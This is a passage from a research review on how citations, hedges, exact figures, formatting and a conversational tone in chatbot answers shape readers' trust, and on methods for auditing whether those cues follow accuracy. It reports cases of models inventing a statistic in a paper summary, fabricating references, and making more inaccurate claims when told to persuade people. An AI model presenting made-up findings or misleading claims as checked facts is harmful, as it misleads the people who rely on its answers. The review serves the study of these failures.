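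Sources helped with or without an explanation. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7 points. By the same arithmetic as for random hedges, the explanation improves people's answers on average only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Most chatbots would be right more often than that on everyday questions, but the explanation would still lead people to accept more of their wrong answers.

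Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave readers a reason to doubt the answer. One began with "yes" to the question about Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, making Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was none. The researchers did not plant these contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

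### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict partly because they measured different things. Ding and colleagues, like Li and Aral, asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues also recorded which answer people gave. Kim and colleagues' ratings alone would look much like the results of the other two experiments. Sources raised people's ratings of how well wrong answers were justified from 2.81 to 3.90, even though they made people less likely to accept those answers. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some of these people had found the error, so their confidence was warranted.

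*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less with this interface than without it, but their reliance on the model did not fall significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

The quality of the links matters too. Kim and colleagues checked that their links were real and relevant, and found that the linked pages tended to be accurate even when the chatbot's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one could often find the right answer. Readers who opened a random link in Ding and colleagues' experiment could learn only that the citation was irrelevant, and those who opened a broken link in Li and Aral's could learn even less. None of the three experiments tested both right and wrong answers with both good and bad links,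 so none can show what happens when a wrong answer comes with sources that seem to support it. This gap is serious because real chatbots' citations often fail to support their claims, and across the six chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the share of answers with citations had no significant correlation with accuracy.

Whether people can open the links should also make a difference. In an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*, they could not. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine, with source icons under it, a confidence label or nothing extra. This came close to testing the effect of citations' appearance alone, and that effect was tiny. People did not rate answers with source icons as significantly more accurate than answers with nothing extra. Small differences in trust between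 some of the formats disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

But opening links explains only part of Kim and colleagues' result, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 19.5% of the time if they had no links, 24.2% if they had links but opened none, and 37.0% if they opened at least one. People with links opened at least one for a quarter of these answers. The overall gain was about 8 points. Nearly 5 of those points appear even among people who opened nothing, and the higher accuracy of people who opened a link accounts for about 3.

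*Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that the benefit came less from the contents of the links than from the credibility of the sites. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they rejected more wrong ones, since a respectable link under a wrong answer ought to make it more convincing. Some readers may have picked up hints from the web addresses, which were visible without clicking. People also chose whether to click, so those who didn't may have known more about the question. The gain among people who opened no links is less than two standard errors from zero, so it may be partly due to chance.

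The three sets of results are compatible if having citations or links slightly raises trust in any answer, while an accurate source helps the minority of readers who open it to reject a wrong answer. Which effect matters more in daily use then depends largely on how often people open the sources.

### How often people check

Checking was most common when researchers were watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people over video as they answered questions with ChatGPT and thought aloud. These participants checked sources in 64% of the cases where sources were available. In the main experiment, which people did online and alone, the rate was 26%. Checking also varied greatly from person to person. Of the 119 people who opened any links, 45 opened them for all four answers that included links.

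Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation as a check. This takes less effort than opening a page, but they recorded it for only 10% of answers. Of the participants with citations, 42% did it at least once. Those with five citations were more likely to do so than those with one (59 of 101 against 24 of 96), though the mouse is also more likely to cross a citation by accident when there are five.

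The rate is far lower in ordinary web searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

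The researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview and collected the Overviews in April, by which time some may have changed, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. Many searches also need no checking, and Google users may behave differently from people who consult a chatbot. Still, the rate contrasts sharply with what people report. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods.

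In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link were about 13 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong answer than people who had links but opened none. If opening the link caused that difference, a checking rate of one in four would raise readers' average accuracy on wrong answers by roughly 3 points, and a rate of one in a hundred would raise it by roughly a tenth of a point.

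### When people check and still accept the answer

When participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened at least one accurate, relevant link, they still agreed with Theta's wrong answers 63% of the time. They may have skimmed the page, opened the least useful of the three links or failed to notice that the source contradicted the answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw the AI's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of this gain came from the passages.

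The physicians' decisions closely followed their view of the evidence:

| Situation | Physician saw a supporting passage | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when they found no support for it, but they usually gave up a correct answer of their own when they thought a passage supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues attribute these switches to passages that discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. They say such a citation may be more dangerous than none because it makes an answer look verified.

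The figures for wrong AI answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive. Physicians already persuaded by the AI's answer may have been more likely to see support in the text. The result still shows that counting clicks is a poor measure of checking, because all of these readers had the text in front of them and many still accepted the error. To settle the matter, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that presents right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it, or with no passages at all.

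### Marking which claims have support

Because readers seldom check answers themselves, a system could compare its claims with other sources and display the result. Li and Aral tested a version of this with 817 of their participants, who saw answers with coloured highlighting but no links. Green meant that Google Search had found content similar to a statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The colours indicated agreement with other web pages, not the model's own confidence, although Li and Aral describe them as showing the AI's certainty. The researchers added the colours by hand, putting green on statements with valid references and orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online.

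Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average and willingness to share by 0.179. Li and Aral conclude that showing certainty makes people trust AI answers less, whether that certainty is high or low. The design doesn't support this conclusion for high certainty, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. Participants saw either both colours or only orange, which marked doubtful text, and trust was 0.338 points lower with only orange. If between a third and a half of the answers had only orange, the two-colour version would have changed trust by no more than about 0.04 points in either direction, and most of the average fall would have come from the orange-only answers.

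Other sources disputed the orange claims, so a fall in trust isn't necessarily a failure. Ideally, readers would doubt the orange claims and keep trusting the green ones. Li and Aral asked for ratings of whole answers, so their results can't show whether that happened.

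## Measuring how specific detail, formatting and a conversational style move readers

Readers can open a link under an answer to see evidence, but bullet points and a friendly tone provide none, so any trust they add comes from appearance alone. A specific fact can be a good reason to believe a conclusion, but specific detail may just make an answer look better researched, as when it gives "1,417 metres" instead of "around 1,400 metres".

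Several experiments show that specific detail influences people, but in most of them people judged human advisers or talked to an AI that was trying to change their minds. There is much less evidence on formatting, and experiments on conversational style have produced conflicting results.

### Exact figures

People take an exact figure as a sign that the speaker is sure. In a study by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), participants thought that people who answered questions with figures like "2,611 miles" were more confident than those who gave figures like "2,600 miles", as InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports. In a second experiment, 163 people played a price-guessing game in which they saw audience members' suggestions, such as $60 or $63, and chose which of these people would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had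 given more exact prices. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* adds that charlatans could exploit this preference by giving falsely precise figures.

The preference makes some sense with human advisers. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people estimated uncertain quantities, estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and people were more confident in them. The number of figures was informative about accuracy even when people's own confidence ratings were also available.

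How much an exact figure impresses people depends on who gives it and where. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain that, by the norms of conversation, listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be only as exact as the speaker's knowledge allows and the task requires, so they take an exact number as a sign that the speaker knows. In their earlier experiments, people relied more on exact expressions, but not when they had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. *Context, precision, and social perception*, which compares phrases such as "forty-nine minutes" and "around fifty minutes", also finds that the impression a speaker makes depends on the setting.

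None of these experiments used a chatbot, so they don't show how much an exact figure adds to trust in an AI answer. If Zhang and Schwarz's explanation carries over, readers will treat a chatbot's exact figures like an expert's if they already trust it and discount them if they distrust it. A direct test could ask readers how likely each of the two Lake Baikal answers is to be true. Logically, the exact version should score lower, because "around 1,400 metres" is true whenever "1,417 metres" is, and is also true of many other depths. Readers who rated the exact version higher would be treating its exactness as evidence that the chatbot had looked the depth up.

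A chatbot can produce such a figure when nobody has measured anything. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), the researcher Sam Illingworth describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. Claude replied that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change by members of two community groups. It did not study memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had helped write the paper, and he remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked".

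### Answers packed with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of factual detail on a much larger scale, with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and rated it again. The researchers had told the models to change people's minds, using one of eight strategies picked at random.

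Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a comparison group that had no such conversation. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the simple instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

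The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate, so in their conversations a large number of facts was a sign of lower reliability. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. The number of claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25. By these figures, people saw roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of at most 8 and 2. The accuracy of GPT-4.5 fell by 14 points in one experiment and by 10 in another.

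It is less clear that the number of claims caused the persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, and the strategies differed in other ways too. Another of their methods also suggests that something else mattered. They had two Llama models write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a scoring model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points.

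Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose, but persuasion did not. The share rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. It shows only that false claims had no special advantage, not that people spotted them.

Participants rated their agreement with a political position, not the chance that the AI's claims were correct, so the results don't measure cue use. People can become more supportive of a policy while doubting some of the arguments for it.

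Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, come closer to measuring belief in a factual claim. They asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it, and rated it again. To find out which features of the conversation mattered, the researchers changed one at a time:

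| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| People told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

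Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. GPT-4 still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A typical claim was that a horizontal rod along the top edge of the flag on the Moon held it out.

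Costello and colleagues warn against reading this as the effect of specific facts alone. The instruction removed facts, exact details and citations together, and it also ruled out reasoned counterargument. Any of these could account for much of the difference. The experiment could also reliably detect the impact of a change to the conversation only if that change weakened the effect by more than half.

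The version with short replies is evidence against a simple rule that more claims persuade more. It had about half as many words as the standard version and 8.5 fewer claims per conversation. At Hackenburg and colleagues' rate of 0.30 points per claim, it should have lowered belief by about 2.6 points less. Instead, it lowered belief by an estimated 2.7 points more, and the 95% interval, from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, excludes that prediction. The rate was measured on political opinions and may not apply to conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on finding the right counterevidence rather than supplying a lot of it. By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted longer explanations more, but those readers were judging answers to quiz questions and had no belief of their own to defend.

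Being persuaded by facts was mostly good in these conversations, since many popular conspiracy theories are false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the same readiness made people vulnerable to models whose claims were often wrong. Neither team varied the number of claims and their accuracy independently, which would be necessary to find out whether people can tell the two situations apart.

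### Formatting

There is little direct evidence on how formatting affects belief. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) compared page designs in a survey of 606 people. Each participant read four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. One group saw all four on a page that looked like ChatGPT, another on a page that looked like Wikipedia, and a third as raw text. Two of each person's texts came from Wikipedia and two from ChatGPT, in random combinations.

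People found the texts about equally credible in all three designs. The sample was larger than the 403 to 480 people the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a small effect, so page design is unlikely to have a large effect, at least for these texts. People mentioned design most often in Fogg's survey on websites, but websites range from amateurish to professional, and people may mention design often without giving it much weight.

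Huschens and colleagues changed the page around the text but not the text itself, so their comparison provides little evidence about the effects of headings, bullet points, tables or bold type. It also doesn't show whether a neat page makes mistakes harder to notice, because the researchers had checked the ChatGPT texts and found no major errors.

People can like a text better without believing it more. Participants rated ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, but no more competent or trustworthy. Similarly, human raters and models trained on their choices often prefer formatted answers, but the raters may prefer them because they are easier to scan rather than more convincing. Someone looking for one step in a recipe has good reason to want a numbered list, whether or not they trust the recipe.

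Separating formatting's effect on ease of use from its effect on trust would take an experiment in which readers see the same right and wrong answers as plain paragraphs and as formatted text, then rate how easy each answer is to use and how likely it is to be right. The wording would have to stay the same, because a chatbot that turns a paragraph into bullet points often drops the words that connect claims, including some hedges, and readers might trust the list more because of those omissions.

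### Conversational style

Experimenters have used "conversational style" to mean several things, including a personable tone, politeness, fluent wording and the back-and-forth of a chat. This may explain some of the disagreement between their results.

The most direct evidence that a conversational tone can make errors more believable comes from an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, described in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible.

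Liao and Sundar explain the result by pointing to a common belief that machines lack human qualities such as intuition. They say a chatbot that talks like a person weakens this belief and the scepticism that goes with it. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question.

McVerry's account gives no effect sizes, so the difference could be small. Every answer in the experiment was false, so it also can't show whether the style would have raised trust in correct answers by the same amount. If it did, readers would accept more errors but be no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

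In a Radboud University experiment described in *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. Eloquence therefore raised the ratings about as much as errors lowered them, but the equal ratings don't show how large either effect was. The two chatbots would also have scored the same if users had barely noticed the errors and barely cared about the wording.

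A friendly manner doesn't always make people less careful. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025) found no significant difference in trust between humanlike and machine-like wording. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin), people took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot, and those with a polite chatbot were less likely to fall for its false answers.

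Costello and colleagues' conversations also offer little evidence that warmth persuades. When they told GPT-4 to inform people rather than persuade them, it did far less to build rapport (by 1.4 standard deviations), but belief fell by about as much. Across the conversations they analysed, belief tended to fall further when GPT-4 gave more evidence and referred more to sources and experts, but not when it built more rapport. However, these people were defending their own beliefs against an AI that had plenty of arguments. Tone may matter more to someone who has no opinion about ginger and cancer, and so has less to go on.

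Conversations seem to persuade people more than single messages do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and that the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. The messages therefore had about 66% to 71% of the effect of the conversations. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The 95% interval was 58% to 101%, so this result is compatible with Hackenburg's. Neither study shows that the chat format makes the same claims more believable, because a conversation also lets the AI make more claims and answer objections.

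Liao and Sundar also tested whether letting people check the health advice would counteract the effect of the chatbot's manner. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to press a button to check it before continuing, some could press the button if they wished, and some had neither. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Those who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims.

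As with opening links, the result for the optional button could partly reflect who chose to press it. The compulsory button avoids this problem if the comparison includes everyone assigned to it. Nearly half of the people who had a choice checked, a far higher share than in ordinary web searches. But these participants knew they were testing a new product, and the button was right in front of them.

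## Auditing how well a model's cues follow its accuracy

Measuring cue validity requires an audit of a chatbot's answers, because the experiments on readers measure cue use. The audit's result applies only to the model and the kind of question tested, and the developer's next release can make it out of date.

### From questions to scored claims

An audit begins with questions like the ones people ask. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) used a set of real user queries alongside PopQA, a set of questions built from a database and full of obscure names. Obscure questions produce more errors to study, but the results are less informative about everyday use. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.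 Using equal numbers keeps programming questions from far outnumbering those on medicine and law, but the overall average then describes a mix of topics that no real group of users asks about.

The auditor should also test the chatbot as its users get it, with the default settings, including web search if that is normally on. Researchers often tell a model to hedge when it is unsure or to supply five references, but this shows what the model does on request, which may differ from what it does unprompted.

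Next, the auditor splits each answer into claims. An answer about Lake Baikal may be right about the country and wrong about the depth, and a hedge on the depth should count only for that claim. Length and headings apply to the whole answer. Claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together, so a thousand claims from a hundred answers carry less information than a thousand claims from separate answers. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) accounted for this in its margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of single references.

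Someone then scores each claim against a trusted source. It makes sense to strip out hedges, links and formatting before grading, because they could sway the grader. Readers in Oliveira and colleagues' study leaned more on surface features as the material got denser. Refusals to answer need their own category. In large audits, another language model does the grading and people check a sample. In Seo and colleagues' study, human annotators labelled 200 examples for each measure and agreed well with the model (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

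After grading, the auditor records the cues. Links and bullet points are easy to count, but hedges vary in strength, so researchers give each claim a decisiveness score. This score is the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, based only on its wording. A language model usually does this scoring too, following examples from surveys of human readers. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model's scores for short answers had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings.

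### Estimating the model's own certainty

Counting correct answers shows whether a model's hedges follow its accuracy, but not why they fail to. The model may have no sign that an answer is doubtful, or it may have one that its wording doesn't reflect. To tell these cases apart, auditors estimate the model's intrinsic confidence.

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the auditor can take the probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to add up to 1. If A gets 0.30, B gets 0.10, and C and D get 0.05 each, the model's confidence in A is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several methods on 23 versions of small and medium-sized models, and rescaled letter probabilities were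 the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.11. When the models also had to express their confidence in words, the letter probabilities that those words should reflect became less well calibrated, and their ECE rose to 0.28.

Token probabilities work less well for free text, because a model can word the same answer in many ways, which splits the probability among them. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.54, worse than the 0.49 for the models' hedges. Many commercial developers also don't give outsiders access to these probabilities.

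The auditor can also ask the model in a new prompt whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true", as Steyvers and colleagues did with trivia questions. A cruder version asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Such percentages were the worst calibrated measure in Terranova and colleagues' comparison, and they clustered on multiples of five. Models can be very unreliable at checking facts when they lack the relevant knowledge. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

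Agreement among samples needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor asks the same question $k$ more times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and counts how many of the new answers $A_i$ contradict the original answer $A$:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A\text{ contradicts }A_i]$$

Yona, Aharoni and Geva estimated a model's confidence in an answer by sampling 20 extra answers and calculating the share that didn't contradict it. If the original answer puts Lake Baikal's depth at 1,417 metres and 7 of the 20 contradict it, the estimated confidence is 0.65. The standard error is about 0.11, so 20 samples are too few to distinguish a confidence of 0.65 from one of 0.75.

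A related method groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which share no words but are the same answer. One test puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If 13 of 20 answers fall into one group, 5 into another and 2 into a third, their entropy, a common measure of spread, is

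$$H=-\sum_g p_g\ln p_g=-(0.65\ln 0.65+0.25\ln 0.25+0.10\ln 0.10)\approx 0.86$$

Uncertainty over meanings would be 0 if all 20 answers meant the same thing. It was the most robust signal tested in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), but the many extra runs take a lot of compute.

All of these methods measure what the model tends to produce, which can be consistently wrong, so an auditor still has to check the facts. Suppose a model's training data repeatedly and wrongly gave Lake Baikal's depth as 1,417 metres. The model might give that figure 20 times out of 20, with a high probability each time, and confirm it when asked. Its samples would form a single group with an entropy of 0. Liang and colleagues describe a maths question on which a very small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, although its internal activity resembled uncertainty. Methods that read internal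 activity might therefore catch some repeated errors, but this is only one example.

Sampling a model's answer several times may be better at exposing a fabricated source than a widespread misconception, because the model is less likely to repeat an error it makes up afresh each time. In Xu and colleagues' repeated runs, real references recurred much more often than invented ones.

### Scoring faithfulness

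For an answer with one claim, the faithfulness score is simply

$$f=1-|\mathrm{dec}-\mathrm{conf}|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers without hedging, so each has a decisiveness of 1. Its confidence is 0.95 in nine of them and 0.15 in the other. The nine score 0.95 each and the doubtful one scores 0.15, for an average of 0.87. The average looks good even though the model didn't hedge the only answer that needed it.

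Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this by giving every level of confidence the same weight. The auditor divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bands of equal width, usually ten, averages $f$ over the answers in each band, and then averages the $B$ bands that contain answers:

$$\mathrm{cMFG}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|I_b|}\sum_{i\in I_b}f_i$$

Here $I_b$ is the set of answers in band $b$. The example's answers fall into only two bands, so its cMFG is (0.95 + 0.15) / 2, or 0.55. If the model had hedged the doubtful answer to a decisiveness of 0.15, the plain average would have risen only from 0.87 to 0.96, but the cMFG from 0.55 to 0.98.

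Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording ignores its confidence. That is right for a model that never hedges, if its answers fill all the bands. But a model that attached the same hedge to everything could do better. With a constant decisiveness $d$, the expected score is

$$1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

which is 0.66 for a mild hedge ($d=0.8$) and 0.75 for a lukewarm one ($d=0.5$). A model can therefore raise its cMFG by hedging more in general, without hedging the right answers. This probably happened when Yona, Aharoni and Geva told Gemini Ultra to express uncertainty. Its cMFG on PopQA rose from 0.54 to 0.70, but in the best-scoring cases they plotted, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated. An audit that uses cMFG should report that correlation too.

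### Comparing validity with use

Once the auditor has graded the claims and recorded the cues, they can calculate validity by subtraction alone. The table shows an invented audit of 200 answers, of which 140 are correct. Its last column gives an invented result from an experiment on readers.

| Cue | Correct with the cue | Correct without it | Validity (points) | Effect on readers' estimates (points) |
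|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 72 of 100 (72%) | 68 of 100 (68%) | +4 | +12 |
| Hedge | 16 of 40 (40%) | 124 of 160 (77.5%) | −37.5 | −15 |

Readers give the citations too much weight, raising their estimates of an answer's accuracy three times as much as they should. They give the hedges too little weight. A hedged answer is 37.5 percentage points less likely to be right, but readers lower their estimates by only 15 points.

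The 200 answers support the finding about hedges much more strongly than the one about citations. The 95% interval for the hedge's validity runs from about 21 to 54 points, so readers' 15 points is too small even if the true validity is at the lower end. For citations, the interval runs from about −9 to +17, which includes zero and 12. To rule out a validity of 12 after measuring 4, the auditor would need about 250 answers with citations and 250 without.

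A valid cue can also miss most errors. In the example, 36 of the 60 wrong answers have no hedge. If readers rated answers only by whether they were hedged, their AUC would be 0.64, because many pairs of right and wrong answers would be tied. The auditor should therefore report how many errors are hedged as well as how often hedged answers are wrong.

The comparison also requires both figures to be on the same scale. Steyvers and colleagues asked readers for the probability that an answer was correct, so their results can go directly into the last column. Most experiments on citations can't provide this probability, because they measured trust on a 1-to-7 or 1-to-10 scale or recorded whether people agreed with the answer. The readers should also see the audited model's own hedges and links, since even similar phrases like "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" have very different effects.

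### When another feature explains the difference

Citations may appear to predict accuracy only because the model cites more often on easy topics. The example's 200 answers could be divided like this:

| Topic | Correct with a citation | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Medicine | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Both | 72 of 100 (72%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

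Within each topic, cited and uncited answers are equally accurate. The 4-point difference arises because 60 of the cited answers are about geography, compared with 40 of the uncited ones. Readers know what they asked about, so a citation gives them no information about accuracy that they couldn't infer from the topic.

Cues can also be confounded with each other. If 15 of the 40 hedged answers had citations and 25 did not, the uncited answers would include ten more hedged ones. Because hedged answers are correct much less often, that difference alone would make the uncited answers about 3.75 points less accurate than the cited ones. A reader who had already noticed the hedge would then learn almost nothing more from the citation.

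The simplest remedy is to compare answers that differ in one cue but share a topic and all other cues. With many cues, these groups become too small, and the auditor has to fit a regression that estimates each cue's weight with the others held constant. This adjusted weight is also the right one to compare with the results of most experiments on readers, because those experiments change one cue and leave the rest of the answer the same.

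### Hedges

Few published audits carry out every step. Most of those on hedges compare wording with intrinsic confidence and leave out its relation to accuracy.

In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested GPT and Gemini models and found that they never hedged on ordinary questions, even when a model gave contradictory answers to the same question. In 2026, Yona and colleagues put the typical cMFG of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. A model could reach most of that range by attaching the same mild hedge to every answer, so these scores are weak evidence that hedges follow confidence at all.

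A model could still use hedges consistently in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% certain, readers could in principle learn what its "perhaps" meant. Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, then calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing each hedge.

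These averages carried over fairly well to new questions from the same set, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, compared with 0.12 to 0.29 on different sets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned how much to trust a "likely" from GPT-5 in one subject could therefore be badly misled in another.

Different hedges also corresponded to similar average confidence. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of this average across hedges was 8% to 29% of the mean, and it was lowest for the two Gemini 3 models. Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for one of the larger Qwen models, though it hardly changed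 for a small one. So for many models, whether an answer has a hedge probably matters more than which hedge it has.

The results of an audit in English may not hold for other languages. Terranova and colleagues gave their models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Calibration was significantly better in English than in any other language except French, and it still differed by language after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

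The same hedge can also convey different levels of confidence to readers of different languages. Terranova and colleagues asked ten people per language for the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's wording suggested. They kept the ratings of the seven to ten who passed the attention checks. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than speakers of the other five languages, while Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases, and native speakers did not check them in every language before the study, so unnatural wording may explain part of the difference. Even within a language, the typical range was 22 to 29 points wide, and a single decisiveness score does not show this disagreement.

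### Citations and references

The number of references can't indicate reliability if it never changes. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, put 30 questions to nine chatbots in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references. Claude gave ten references every time, which the researchers suspect was a fixed setting, while ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1. The researchers also scored each reference for features such as relevance, accuracy and the authority of its source. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.5 out of 20, and those from Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 11.7. The researchers did not compare the accuracy of answers with and without references, so their audit doesn't measure the cue validity of references.

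When models write references from memory, a correct format is weak evidence that the source exists. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of computer science papers and obtained about 332,000 references. Half were invalid, with rates ranging from 14% for DeepSeek to 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Hunyuan. Among references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help. Xu and colleagues note that asking for a list of papers differs from normal use, where references come up in the course of an argument, so these rates are not estimates for everyday answers.

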